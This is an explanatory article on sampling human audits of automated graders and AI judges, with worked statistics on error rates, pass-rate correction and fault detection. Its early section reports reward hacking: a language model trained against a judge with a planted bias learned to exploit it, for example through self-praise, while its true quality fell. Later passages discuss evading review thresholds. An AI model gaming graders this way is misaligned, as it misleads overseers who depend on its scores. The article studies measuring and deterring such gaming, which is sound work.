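# Random human audits of automated graders: how many decisions to check, what deters gaming, and what it costs

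## What is a random audit of an automated grader, and why must it be random?

An automated grader is any program that decides whether a piece of work passes or what score it gets. The work may be a school essay, a software change, or an answer written by an AI system. Suppose a grader makes 100,000 pass-or-fail decisions, and the people responsible for it have time to check 2,000 of them. How they choose those 2,000 determines what they can conclude about the other 98,000.

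A random audit selects decisions by lottery, with a known probability for each. A person grades the selected work afresh, and that person's verdict (the reference label) becomes the standard for judging the grader. The share of decisions that a person checks is the audit rate, p, which is 2% here. Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* gives a rate of 10% for essays in grades 3 to 8, where a computer assigns the first score and trained people also score one response in ten. The alternative to a lottery is a targeted check, in which people review a decision because it seems doubtful or because somebody appealed. Targeted checks are often a good way to find mistakes but a poor way to learn how many there are.

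### How automated graders go wrong

Graders come in several forms. A test suite runs software and compares its behaviour with the expected results. An essay-scoring engine computes features of the text, such as grammar and organisation, and turns them into a score. A language model judge reads the work along with written instructions. In *LLM judges on trial*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives the usual reason for using such judges, that human grading is slow and expensive, and warns that some of their errors look systematic. For instance, judges tend to give higher grades to output from models in their own family.

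Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

The noise term is chance error. Schaus and Ronval (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash four times over the same 435 handwritten geometry papers from a Belgian entrance exam. On 23 papers (5.3%), some runs gave a pass and others a fail. Those papers averaged 19.88 points, just below the pass mark of 20. Over the whole group the variation cancelled out, so the mean score changed by less than a tenth of a point between runs.

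A grader's bias leans one way, so it doesn't average out. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human reference and the harshest 189 below it. Asking the same model again made its score steadier but no more accurate. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on the human scores but failed on those of one harsh model, Amazon's Nova Lite. Correlation with human scores, which people commonly use to choose a grader, would not have exposed any of this, because it was about the same for all 12 models (between 0.47 and 0.56).

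Another problem is gaming, which means getting the grader's approval by means other than doing the task well. Wang and colleagues deliberately induced it by giving a judge a known weakness, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves, and training a small language model to maximise the judge's score. In six of eight setups, the model learned to exploit the weakness, and the judge's score kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. The model that learned self-praise on medical questions fell from 42.8 to 36.1 on HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, while the same training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4.

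Gaming exploits a grader's biases, and the two can be hard to tell apart. *AI-assisted Writing* (Hao, 2026) reports that e-rater, the scoring engine of the testing organisation ETS, gave AI-generated essays higher scores than trained human raters did. ETS had trained the engine on essays by people, whose good language usually comes with good reasoning, but AI text can have good language without much good reasoning. This error can appear without anyone intending to cheat, though anyone who learns of it can exploit it. The error also means that a grader's accuracy on last year's work is weak evidence of its accuracy on this year's.

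### Counting the mistakes

A pass-or-fail grader can make two mistakes. A false pass accepts work that should fail, and a false fail rejects work that should pass. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests language models on questions about statutes, has real proportions for both, from a language model judge and two human raters who assessed the same answers. Scaled up to 100,000 decisions, they look like this:

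| | Human check: should pass | Human check: should fail | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grader passes | 61,200 | 900 (false passes) | 62,100 |
| Grader fails | 10,800 (false fails) | 27,100 | 37,900 |
| Total | 72,000 | 28,000 | 100,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of good work that the grader passes, here 61,200 out of 72,000, or 85%. Specificity is the share of bad work that it fails, here 27,100 out of 28,000, or about 97%. The grader is strict, with 12 false fails for every false pass. It sometimes failed answers that were consistent with the facts but underspecified, which a human rater would have passed.

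The 88.3% agreement between grader and humans is not enough to summarize the table, because a program that passed everything would still agree with the humans 72% of the time here, with a specificity of zero. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) points out that any judge that accepts most answers looks accurate whenever most answers are right.

The grader's own pass rate is also misleading. It is 62.1% in the table, although 72% of the work is good. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the pass rate can be too low or too high, depending on how much of the work is good. If only 10% of a batch were good, the same grader would pass about 11.4% of it, which is too many. A short formula can correct the pass rate using the grader's sensitivity and specificity, but those two numbers have to come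 from human checks.

### Why doubtful and appealed decisions are not enough

Many language model judges can attach a probability to each verdict, and rechecking the least certain verdicts helps improve accuracy, so it seems sensible to use the only 2,000 checks available on those. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) let a very cheap judge called JEV settle the cases where its confidence was high and passed the rest to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 pairs of answers, the combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone and cost 41% as much.

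Reviewing only low-confidence decisions cannot give the grader's overall error rate, because it misses the errors made with high confidence. In the same study, when GPT-6 picked the wrong answer from a pair, it reported a confidence of 0.9 or more in 25% to 41% of cases.

A second automated grader doesn't reliably find these errors either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, took the errors JEV was most confident about and checked how three other language model judges had ruled on the same items. The judges repeated JEV's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected if they had erred independently.

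Software that looks for wrong labels has a related weakness. It trains a model on the existing labels and flags those to which the model assigns low probability. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes a collection of 400,000 labelled documents in which the errors were so frequent and consistent that the model learned the wrong convention and assigned it high probability. The paper concludes that establishing the error rate requires human review.

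Appeals leave a different gap because they turn up false fails but very few false passes. In the Belgian exam, the human examiners occasionally clicked the wrong box, for example awarding full marks to a blank answer. Schaus and Ronval found that when students reviewed their papers, they generally caught the slips that lowered their marks, but nobody reported a slip in their own favour.

Appeal rules can affect which tests get rechecked. In Texas, a human rescore can raise a mark but never lower it, and an appeal that changes nothing costs $50, according to *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (The Dallas Morning News, 2025). Out of more than 3 million reading tests, about 21,600 had gone to rescoring, and 28% of those changed, which is about 0.2% of all the tests. Neither percentage is the error rate of the scoring. The 28% covers only tests that somebody thought were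 worth risking $50 on, and the 0.2% could be the error rate only if every test without an appeal was scored correctly.

People sometimes misread the result of a targeted check as an overall rate. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of a programming benchmark that grades solutions with tests. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported this as 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks. The audit supports a minimum of about 16% of the whole benchmark (59.4% of 27.6%) and gives no estimate for the problems it didn't cover. The rate among those problems may well be lower, since one would expect tests that reject correct solutions to be more common where models often fail.

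*BAITBENCH* (2026), which measures how often AI agents take planted shortcuts, handles the same situation better. Its human checks focused on difficult cases, especially ones where two language model judges disagreed. Each judge matched the human on 19 of 25 clear cases (76%), and the paper states that this isn't an unbiased estimate of the judges' accuracy.

### What a known probability adds

Suppose the 2,000 checks turn up 234 errors. On their own, those checks show only that the total number of errors is between 234 and 98,234, because each of the 98,000 unchecked decisions could be right or wrong. Choi and colleagues derive bounds of this kind for partial checks of a model's answers, and the same arithmetic applies to a grader's verdicts. In a random audit, the way the sample was chosen provides more information about the total.

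If every decision had a 2% chance of selection, each checked decision represents 50 decisions. Multiplying 234 errors by 50 gives 11,700, the total number of errors in the table above (900 plus 10,800). A real sample would give an estimate a little above or below that. But the method is unbiased, meaning that the average estimate across all the samples the lottery could have produced equals the true count.

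Suppose decision i has probability pᵢ > 0 of being selected, and we count each error the audit finds as 1/pᵢ errors. An error then contributes 1/pᵢ with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, so it contributes 1 on average. A correct decision always contributes 0. The expected total is therefore the number of errors. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after a 1952 paper. The argument doesn't assume that the grader is accurate, that its errors are rare, or that its confidence is informative.

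It assumes that every pᵢ is known and greater than zero. Checking only doubtful verdicts breaks the second condition, because confident verdicts then have no chance of selection and no weight can correct for that.

The probabilities needn't be equal, though. Say the grader marks 20,000 of its decisions as doubtful and 80,000 as confident, and people check 1,000 at random from each group. With invented numbers that match the total above:

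| Group | Decisions | Checked | Errors found | Each check stands for | Estimated errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubtful | 20,000 | 1,000 | 405 | 20 | 8,100 |
| Confident | 80,000 | 1,000 | 45 | 80 | 3,600 |

The weighted total is again 11,700 errors, a rate of 11.7%. Pooling the checks without weighting them would give 450 errors in 2,000, or 22.5%. Checking only the doubtful group and assuming the rest had no errors would give 8.1%.

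Choi and colleagues tested this design on a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers, so they could check the estimates. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence and repeated the random draw 5,000 times. The estimates centred on the model's real accuracy of 80.54%, even though stated confidence was a poor guide to the actual chance of being right. How to divide a budget between doubtful and confident cases is a separate problem, but any division gives an unbiased estimate of the total if every case has a known, nonzero chance of being checked.

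Such an audit can be small. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes a platform for analysing brain scans whose developers hand-graded a random 20% of their automated judges' verdicts, 272 items. They agreed with 261, or 96%. Because the sample was random, this figure is an estimate for the full set of verdicts, unlike BAITBENCH's 76%.

A random sample corrects few of the grader's errors. In the running example, it corrects 234 and leaves 11,466 in place. It also treats the human verdict as correct, so any mistakes by the checkers carry over into the estimate.

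### Measurement and deterrence

An audit can deter gaming as well as measure the grader's performance. Someone who could game the grader may decide not to because a person might check the result. The number of checks needed scales differently for these two purposes, and much confusion about audit rates comes from mixing them up.

An audit can measure a grader precisely and still do almost nothing to deter gaming, because precision depends on the number of decisions checked, while deterrence depends on the share. Checking a random 2,000 decisions gives almost the same precision whether they are drawn from 100,000 or 10 million. But a gamed submission has a 2% chance of human review in the smaller pool and a 0.02% chance in the larger one.

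A checker who reviews a gamed item may still miss the gaming, and the detection probability, d, is the chance that they recognise it. If the chance of review, p, is 2% and d is one half, the chance of getting caught is 1%. Whether that deters anyone depends on what they stand to gain and lose.

Randomness also matters for deterrence. Under a fixed rule such as "review everything below 0.7 confidence", a cheat can avoid review by submitting work that the grader passes confidently. Under random selection, any submission might be checked. This deters only cheats who know, or at least suspect, that random audits take place, whereas measurement works just as well if the audits are secret.

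Deterrence also works only on a person or system that can change its behaviour in response to audits. A frozen grader, meaning a program that nobody is updating, can't be deterred. Its next decision will be the same whether people audit 2% of its decisions or 50%, and its error rate on the same kind of work falls only if people repair or replace it.

An audit can change how a model trained against the grader behaves, because it can change the model's reward. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), a stronger verifier re-checks accepted answers with a set probability, and any it finds to be hacks lose reward. A person who submits work can also respond to an audit and, unlike the model, may do so just from hearing about it.

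Updating the model behind an automated grader can shift its scores. Sunkavalli found that moving from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average essay score by 133 points out of 1,000. Unlike the model, the vendor that supplies the grader has a stake in whether a customer notices such a shift, if the customer regrades a random sample after every update and can withhold payment or switch vendors.

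## How precisely does a small random sample measure the grader's error?

The random audit in the running example found 234 errors in 2,000 checks, an estimated error rate of 11.7%. A second random sample from the same 100,000 decisions would include different items and might have 220 errors, or 250. The margin of error describes how far such estimates usually are from the true rate.

### The margin of error

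Record a 1 for every checked decision where the grader was wrong and a 0 where it was right. The estimated error rate is the average of these n numbers. If the true rate is e, each number has mean e. Its square also has mean e, because 0 and 1 are their own squares, so its variance (the mean square minus the squared mean) is e − e², or e(1 − e). Averaging n independent draws divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, and about 95% of samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the truth:

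margin of error = 1.96 × √(e(1 − e) / n)

Take a grader that is wrong 5% of the time. With 500 checks the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 500), or 0.0097, and the margin is 0.019, which is plus or minus 1.9 percentage points. Turning the formula round gives the number of checks for a chosen margin m:

n = 1.96² × e(1 − e) / m²

For a margin of one point this is 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0001, or about 1,825 checks.

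| Checks | Errors expected in the sample | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5 | ±4.3 points |
| 500 | 25 | ±1.9 points |
| 1,825 | 91 | ±1.0 point |
| 7,300 | 365 | ±0.5 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many checks, so the first few hundred checks reduce it the most. In the running example, where the error rate is higher, 2,000 checks give a margin of 1.4 points. The batch of 100,000 therefore contains between 10,300 and 13,100 errors, at the usual 95% confidence.

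The formula requires the error rate, which the audit is meant to measure. A planner can estimate it with a small pilot or assume the worst case of 50%, where a one-point margin takes 9,604 checks. The formula is also unreliable when the sample contains few errors. If 100 checks find 5 errors, it gives a range of 0.7% to 9.3%, while the Wilson interval, which handles small counts better, gives 2.2% to 11.2%. If the checks find no errors, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though the grader may have made errors that the sample missed.

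The margin covers only the luck of the draw. Mistakes by the human checkers don't shrink as the sample grows.

### Why the size of the batch hardly matters

The formula does not include the number of decisions the grader has made. The variance of a single draw depends on the proportion of wrong verdicts, so it is the same for a batch ten times as large with the same proportion.

The formula does assume that the auditor could draw the same decision twice. A real audit never does, and this makes it slightly more precise. With N decisions in the batch, the margin shrinks by a factor called the finite-population correction:

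√((N − n) / (N − 1))

If people check everything, n equals N and the margin is zero, as it should be. If n₀ is the number of checks required without the correction, the number required with it is n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1)/N). For a 5% error rate and a one-point margin:

| Decisions in the batch | Checks needed | Audit rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1,544 | 15.4% |
| 100,000 | 1,793 | 1.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,822 | 0.18% |
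| 10,000,000 | 1,825 | 0.018% |

The batch grows a hundredfold from the first row to the third, but the number of checks rises by only 18%. Almost all of that rise happens before the batch reaches 100,000 decisions.

A fixed percentage is therefore a strange way to set the size of an audit meant to measure error. Checking 10% of a million decisions means 100,000 checks, far more than needed to estimate one overall error rate. For a school that submitted 60 essays, the same rate gives six checks, too few to show how the grader treats that school. Each question needs enough checks on the work it concerns. In the running example, about 1,440 of the 2,000 checks fall on good work and 560 on bad. The audit estimates sensitivity to within 1.8 points and specificity to within 1.5, but the specificity estimate rests on only about 18 false passes.

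### Correcting the pass rate

People usually want to know the pass rate, the share of work that is good, as well as the grader's error rate. The grader's raw figure of 62.1% is almost ten points too low, but the same 2,000 checks can also be used to correct it.

Write θ for the true share of good work and r for the share the grader passes. The grader passes good work at a rate equal to its sensitivity, Se, and passes bad work at a rate of one minus its specificity, Sp, so

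r = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (r + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to language model judges. With the running example's numbers, the numerator is 0.621 + 0.968 − 1 = 0.589, the denominator is 0.85 + 0.968 − 1 = 0.818, and the result is 0.72, which is the correct share.

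The denominator is Youden's J, a standard measure of a test's quality. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the quality of the work. Because the formula divides by J, it magnifies every error in the numerator. A one-point error in r becomes a 1.2-point error in the answer when J is 0.82, and a five-point error when J is 0.2.

Lee and colleagues consider a fairly good judge, with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, that passes 30% of a very large test set. Reducing the full width of the confidence interval for θ to less than ten percentage points takes about 200 human-labelled examples, split equally between good and bad answers.

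### Adding the average audited error

A second method skips sensitivity and specificity altogether. Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. Then:

corrected pass rate = grader's pass rate on everything + average of (human verdict − grader's verdict) in the audit

A false fail counts as +1 in the average, a false pass as −1, and agreement as 0. The 234 errors in the running example would typically be 216 false fails and 18 false passes, so the average is (216 − 18) / 2,000, or 9.9 percentage points. Adding this to 62.1% gives 72.0%. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) named the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* and showed that its confidence intervals hold with no assumptions about the machine that makes the predictions.

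The corrected figure is right on average because the grader's verdicts enter the sum twice, once added (over the whole batch) and once subtracted (over the audit). Since the audit is a random sample of the batch, the two averages are equal in expectation and cancel, leaving the average human verdict. If a broken grader passes everything, its pass rate is 100%, the human verdicts in the audit are 28 points lower on average, and the corrected figure is 72% again. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that the estimate is unbiased at any sample size. Rogan–Gladen has no such guarantee because it divides one estimate by another, and in their simulations it was noticeably biased when only 20 of 2,000 items had human labels.

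Statisticians know a more general version as augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW). It allows unequal chances of selection, and it allows any prediction of the human verdict, mᵢ, in place of the grader's own verdict. The prediction might draw on the length of the work, say, as well as on the verdict. Let Yᵢ be the human verdict on decision i, pᵢ its chance of selection, and Rᵢ equal 1 if the lottery selected it and 0 otherwise:

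estimate = average over all decisions of [ mᵢ + (Rᵢ / pᵢ) × (Yᵢ − mᵢ) ]

On average, Rᵢ / pᵢ is 1, so mᵢ cancels and leaves Yᵢ, however bad the prediction was. Setting every mᵢ to zero gives the Horvitz–Thompson estimator from the previous section.

The cancellation fails if the prediction for an item has already used that item's human label. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the errors then look artificially small and the intervals are too narrow. A team that rewrites its judge's instructions until they fit the audited items therefore needs a fresh sample to correct the judge's scores.

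A bad grader costs precision, though. Suppose the grader flipped a coin for every verdict. The corrected pass rate would still be unbiased, but its margin with 2,000 checks would be 2.9 points, and throwing the grader away and averaging the 2,000 human verdicts would give 2.0. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight, λ:

corrected pass rate = human pass rate in the audit + λ × (grader's pass rate on everything − grader's pass rate in the audit)

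If the audit sample happens to include slightly too many items that the grader passes, the second term lowers the estimate a little. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves the grader's verdicts out of the estimate. The best value depends on how closely the grader's verdicts correlate with the human ones. It is 0 for the coin-flipper and about 0.7 for the grader in the running example.

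The variance formulas in Chen and colleagues' paper, applied to the running example's 2,000 checks, give these margins for the share of good work:

| Method | Margin of error |
| --- | --- |
| Grader's raw pass rate | none that means anything: it is 9.9 points too low |
| Human verdicts alone | ±2.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±1.7 points |
| Prediction-powered | ±1.4 points |
| Prediction-powered with the best λ | ±1.3 points |

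Chen and colleagues prove that the last three methods always come in this order in large samples, unless the grader is perfect. With a weak grader, the gaps are large. They took votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two AI models, and gave each method the human votes on a random 10% of comparisons, between 41 and 49 labels. The two judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals for the win rate averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the tuned method, 0.35 to 0.44 with the plain one and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen. A win rate can only lie between 0 and 1, so an interval 0.96 wide rules out almost nothing. By the simple formula at the start of this section, the same labels without a judge would give an interval at most 0.26 wide, so the judges did not improve precision on these data.

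With so few labels, some analysts prefer an estimate with a little bias and less scatter. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, restrict the judge's error rates to a range estimated from the labelled items. This cut the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also split the items by the judge's confidence. If the range misses the true rates, the estimate is biased, so the method seems better suited to tracking a system from week to week than to settling a dispute.

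### How many human checks the grader can save

A useful grader makes each human check go further. If ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human ones, the tuned method is as precise as a larger sample of human verdicts alone, larger by a factor of up to

1 / (1 − ρ²)

In the running example ρ² is 0.57 and the factor is 2.3, so 2,000 checks plus the grader give the same precision as about 4,700 checks without it. A one-point margin on the share of good work would take about 7,700 checks without the grader and 3,300 with it. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives planning formulas of this kind, which reduce to the classical ones when the machine's predictions are uninformative. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, designs a study the same way, with machine scores for every item and human ratings for a subsample whose size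 follows from the variance.

There is a ceiling on the saving, and it is low in a case that matters a lot for AI. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades cannot cut the required human labels by more than half. The theorem has several conditions:

- The judge and the humans both give pass-or-fail verdicts.
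- The human labels come from a uniform random sample.
- The estimate is unbiased and uses only the verdicts, with no model of how they depend on the content of each item.
- The judge agrees with the humans at least half the time, but no more often than the graded model is right.

The proof has two steps. First, under the first three conditions, no unbiased method can beat the tuned prediction-powered estimate, so the saving is at most a factor of 1 / (1 − ρ²). Second, the condition on agreement means ρ² is at most one half, so that factor is at most two.

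The cap is so low because the judge can be wrong as often as the model it grades. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge agrees with the humans on 90% of the answers. Both then have a 10% error rate, so the humans have about as much error to correct in the judge's grades as they had to measure in the model's answers. The saving factor is 1.25 if the judge's mistakes are split evenly between false passes and false fails, and 1.8 if they are all false fails.

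Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible factor on real benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they used GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges. The factor stayed below two, often well below, except where strong judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 judged chatbot answers, the factor never reached two. Letting a judge report probabilities instead of plain verdicts raised the factor somewhat, to slightly over two for a model a little weaker than the judge, but not for a stronger one.

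These models are old now, but the theorem doesn't depend on them. It compares the judge with whatever it grades, so a better judge doesn't raise the cap if the models it grades improve just as fast. If the judge makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the graded model, the cap rises to 2/ε, so half as many mistakes would allow savings of up to a factor of four. The running example's grader does make fewer mistakes than the model it grades, since it agrees with humans 88.3% of the time and only 72% of the work is good. Dorner and colleagues say that larger savings are possible where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. That is often true of graders with an answer key, and probably less often of a judge reading a long research report.

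Results with Rogan–Gladen are even more discouraging. Lee and colleagues worked out when it beats using the same human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half of the work is good. On Chatbot Arena, they found no judge accurate enough, although the stronger ones came closer. Whether a judge is worth its price also depends on the budget.

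### Why error rates from one system fail on another

An auditor can measure a grader's sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them in the Rogan–Gladen formula for every system it grades, as long as those two rates stay the same. The formula then works however much of the next batch is good. In the earlier batch where only 10% of the work was good, the grader passed 11.4%. With the old sensitivity and specificity, the formula corrects 11.4% to 10%, whereas adding the old average error of 9.9 points would give 21.3%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason.

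The weak point is the assumption that the error rates stay the same. A judge never sees "good work" in the abstract. It sees particular answers, and one system's good answers may be longer or stranger than another's, or its bad ones more plausible. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the resulting error exactly. Let Se and Sp be the rates measured on the old system, J their sum minus one, and Se′ and Sp′ the judge's real rates on the new system:

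bias = [ θ × (Se′ − Se) + (1 − θ) × (Sp − Sp′) ] / J

Suppose the grader in the running example, which has a sensitivity of 85%, is used on a new system. 72% of the new system's answers are also good, but the grader passes only 65% of those good answers. The corrected score then has a bias of 0.72 × (−0.20) / 0.818, or −0.18, and comes out at 54% instead of 72%. A bigger calibration set from the old system would only make people more confident in the wrong number. Two systems are ranked in the wrong order when the difference between their biases favors the worse system by more than the real difference in quality.

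Judges' error rates do seem to vary this much. In Chen and colleagues' Chatbot Arena data, GPT-5.2 had a J of 0.46 when it compared Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.14 when it compared Claude Opus 4 with Qwen3-235B, though each figure rests on fewer than 50 labels. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) used larger samples in *AgentRewardBench*, where experts labeled 1,302 trajectories, the step-by-step records of AI agents doing tasks in a web browser. One GPT-4o judge was correct on about 95% of the trajectories it passed in one set of office tasks, and on about 63% in a harder set from the same platform. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had a different fault, passing only 56% of the trajectories that the experts counted as successes.

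Length may be part of the explanation. In an earlier analysis of the same data, which Ameur and colleagues cite but did not rerun, three judges had sensitivities of 84%, 88% and 88% on the shortest third of trajectories, but 18%, 36% and 48% on the third that were long or had hit the step limit. Correcting each agent's score with error rates from the other agents gave biases from +0.097 to −0.186. Ameur and colleagues caution that the earlier analysis doesn't show that length alone is the cause. Long trajectories may also come from harder tasks, for instance. The researchers have preregistered an experiment to isolate length but have not run it.

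Correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can be worse than not correcting them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 points better, but the raw scores from one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, with error rates shared between the two models, put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J of 0.09, against 0.38 for Qwen's), and the shared correction magnified the resulting error.

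In mathematics, where the two models were practically tied, Fiedler found no clear difference in the judge's J between them, yet the shared correction still declared a winner. Checking first that the error rates look similar is therefore weak protection against this mistake. The tuned prediction-powered method, with labels from each model's own answers, did much better. It found no clear difference between the models in mathematics and picked the right winner in biology. However, even an unbiased method can miss on a single small sample, and this one put the biology gap at 13 to 15 points, with three of its four intervals missing the true value.

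Ameur and colleagues tested the remedy in a simulation with four agents whose trajectories differed in ways that affected the judge's accuracy. They gave the reused correction the exact average error rates for the calibration data, so that any remaining error had to come from carrying those rates over to new agents. Over 250 runs:

| | Reused correction | Random audit of each agent, with AIPW |
| --- | --- | --- |
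| Largest bias for any agent | 0.245 | below 0.003 |
| Average absolute error | 0.168 | 0.021 to 0.023 |
| 95% intervals that contained the truth | 1.6% | 94% to 95% |
| Runs with the full ranking correct | 0 of 250 | most |

The two figures in the last column are for an audit that checked all cases at the same rate and one that checked uncertain cases more often. The simulation assumed that judge errors vary with the trajectory, so it can't show how common that problem is. The paper calls for tests on real agents with live judges.

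In a second simulation by Ameur and colleagues, measuring the judge's error rates separately for each type of trajectory worked less well than a random audit. They divided trajectories into 48 types by length, task and use of tools. With 600 labels, the types with enough labels to be usable covered only 21% of the new agent's work. With 4,800 labels they covered 80%, and the average error was still 0.077. A random audit of 12% of the new agent's own work brought the average error to about 0.02. Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote doesn't always help either, because voting makes the judge wrong more often on trajectories where it is usually wrong.

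A fresh audit works because it samples the decisions it is meant to correct, so nobody has to assume that results from elsewhere apply. But every system then needs its own checks. At a 5% error rate, measuring the grader's error to within 1.9 percentage points takes 500 checks for one system and 5,000 for ten.

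## How many checks does it take to find a biased or broken grader?

Sometimes auditors only need to know whether a grader is faulty, not its exact error rate. The number of checks required depends on the fault. A single check can expose a grader that gives every essay a zero, but a fault that affects one essay in a thousand takes about 3,000 checks to find, and a very slight leniency can take more.

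### Rare faults

Suppose a fault affects a share q of a grader's decisions, and anyone who looks at an affected decision will recognise it. The grader might give full marks to blank answers, for example. One random check misses the fault with probability 1 − q, and n independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, (1 − q)ⁿ has to equal 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q). The numerator is almost exactly −3 and, for small q, the denominator is close to −q, so n is about 3/q. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

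| Share of decisions with the fault | Checks for a 95% chance of seeing it |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The 2,000 checks in the running example have a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 0.15% of decisions, but only an 18% chance of catching one that affects 0.01%. The rule is most useful for faults that should never happen. That grader is already wrong on 11.7% of decisions, so one more ordinary error is little evidence of a fault, but full marks for a blank answer show that something is broken.

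Conversely, if n checks find no fault, the rule puts the fault's rate below 3/n with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, because a series of operations without a complication doesn't show that the complication never happens. If 300 checks of a grader find no fault, the fault could still affect up to 1% of its decisions, or 1,000 in a batch of 100,000.

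*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates that a detector of AI-written text must process 2,995 human-written documents without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. A detector with a rate of exactly 0.1% would pass this audit about one time in 20. The paper adds that the 95% is neither the probability that the rate is below 0.1% nor a prediction that no errors will appear. Auditors who had good reason to distrust the detector beforehand should be less than 95% sure that its rate is that low, even after it passes.

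Requiring a sample with no faults also often fails graders that meet the target. A grader with a true fault rate of 0.02%, a fifth of the 0.1% target, would still show at least one fault in about 45% of these audits. An audit that allows one fault needs about 4,740 checks to support the same limit, and this grader would pass it 75% of the time. The auditors have to choose that rule before they start, because extending the sample after a bad result changes the odds.

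Whether a sample looks clean also depends on how carefully people checked it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the same warning about drug trials that report no side effects. If checkers recognise only half of the faulty decisions they see, finding a fault that affects 1% of decisions takes 600 checks instead of 300.

Auditors must also check the decisions where the fault can occur. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that when a filter selects documents for review, no number of checks on the selected documents can establish an upper limit on how many relevant ones it missed. By the same logic, checking only work that the grader failed can't establish an upper limit on false passes. In the running example, showing that false passes make up less than 0.1% of all decisions takes 2,995 clean checks drawn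 from the whole batch, but only about 1,860 if they all come from the 62,100 passes.

The numbers above concern the share of decisions that are faulty. When the aim is to rule out a given number of faulty decisions, checking a fixed percentage is the right way to plan, although it made little sense for measuring an error rate. A random sample of n from N decisions misses all m faulty ones with probability at most (1 − n/N)ᵐ. To be 95% sure of catching at least one of 100 faulty decisions, people must check about 2,950 out of 100,000, or 295,000 out of 10 million. If only one decision is faulty, they must check 95% of the batch.

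Choosing which items to check more cleverly can't reduce the number of checks much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any reliable audit, even one that uses earlier results to pick each item, needs a number of checks proportional to N/m when the batch is clean. With 5% error rates, the first example requires at least 900 checks on average, so random sampling needs no more than about three times as many checks as the best possible audit.

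### Detecting a bias

A biased grader can be harder to catch than a broken one because no single decision reveals the bias. Lenient and fair graders both make false passes and false fails, but in different proportions. Kim observes that people who validate language model judges against human ratings typically don't justify their sample size, so they may not know how large a bias they could have missed.

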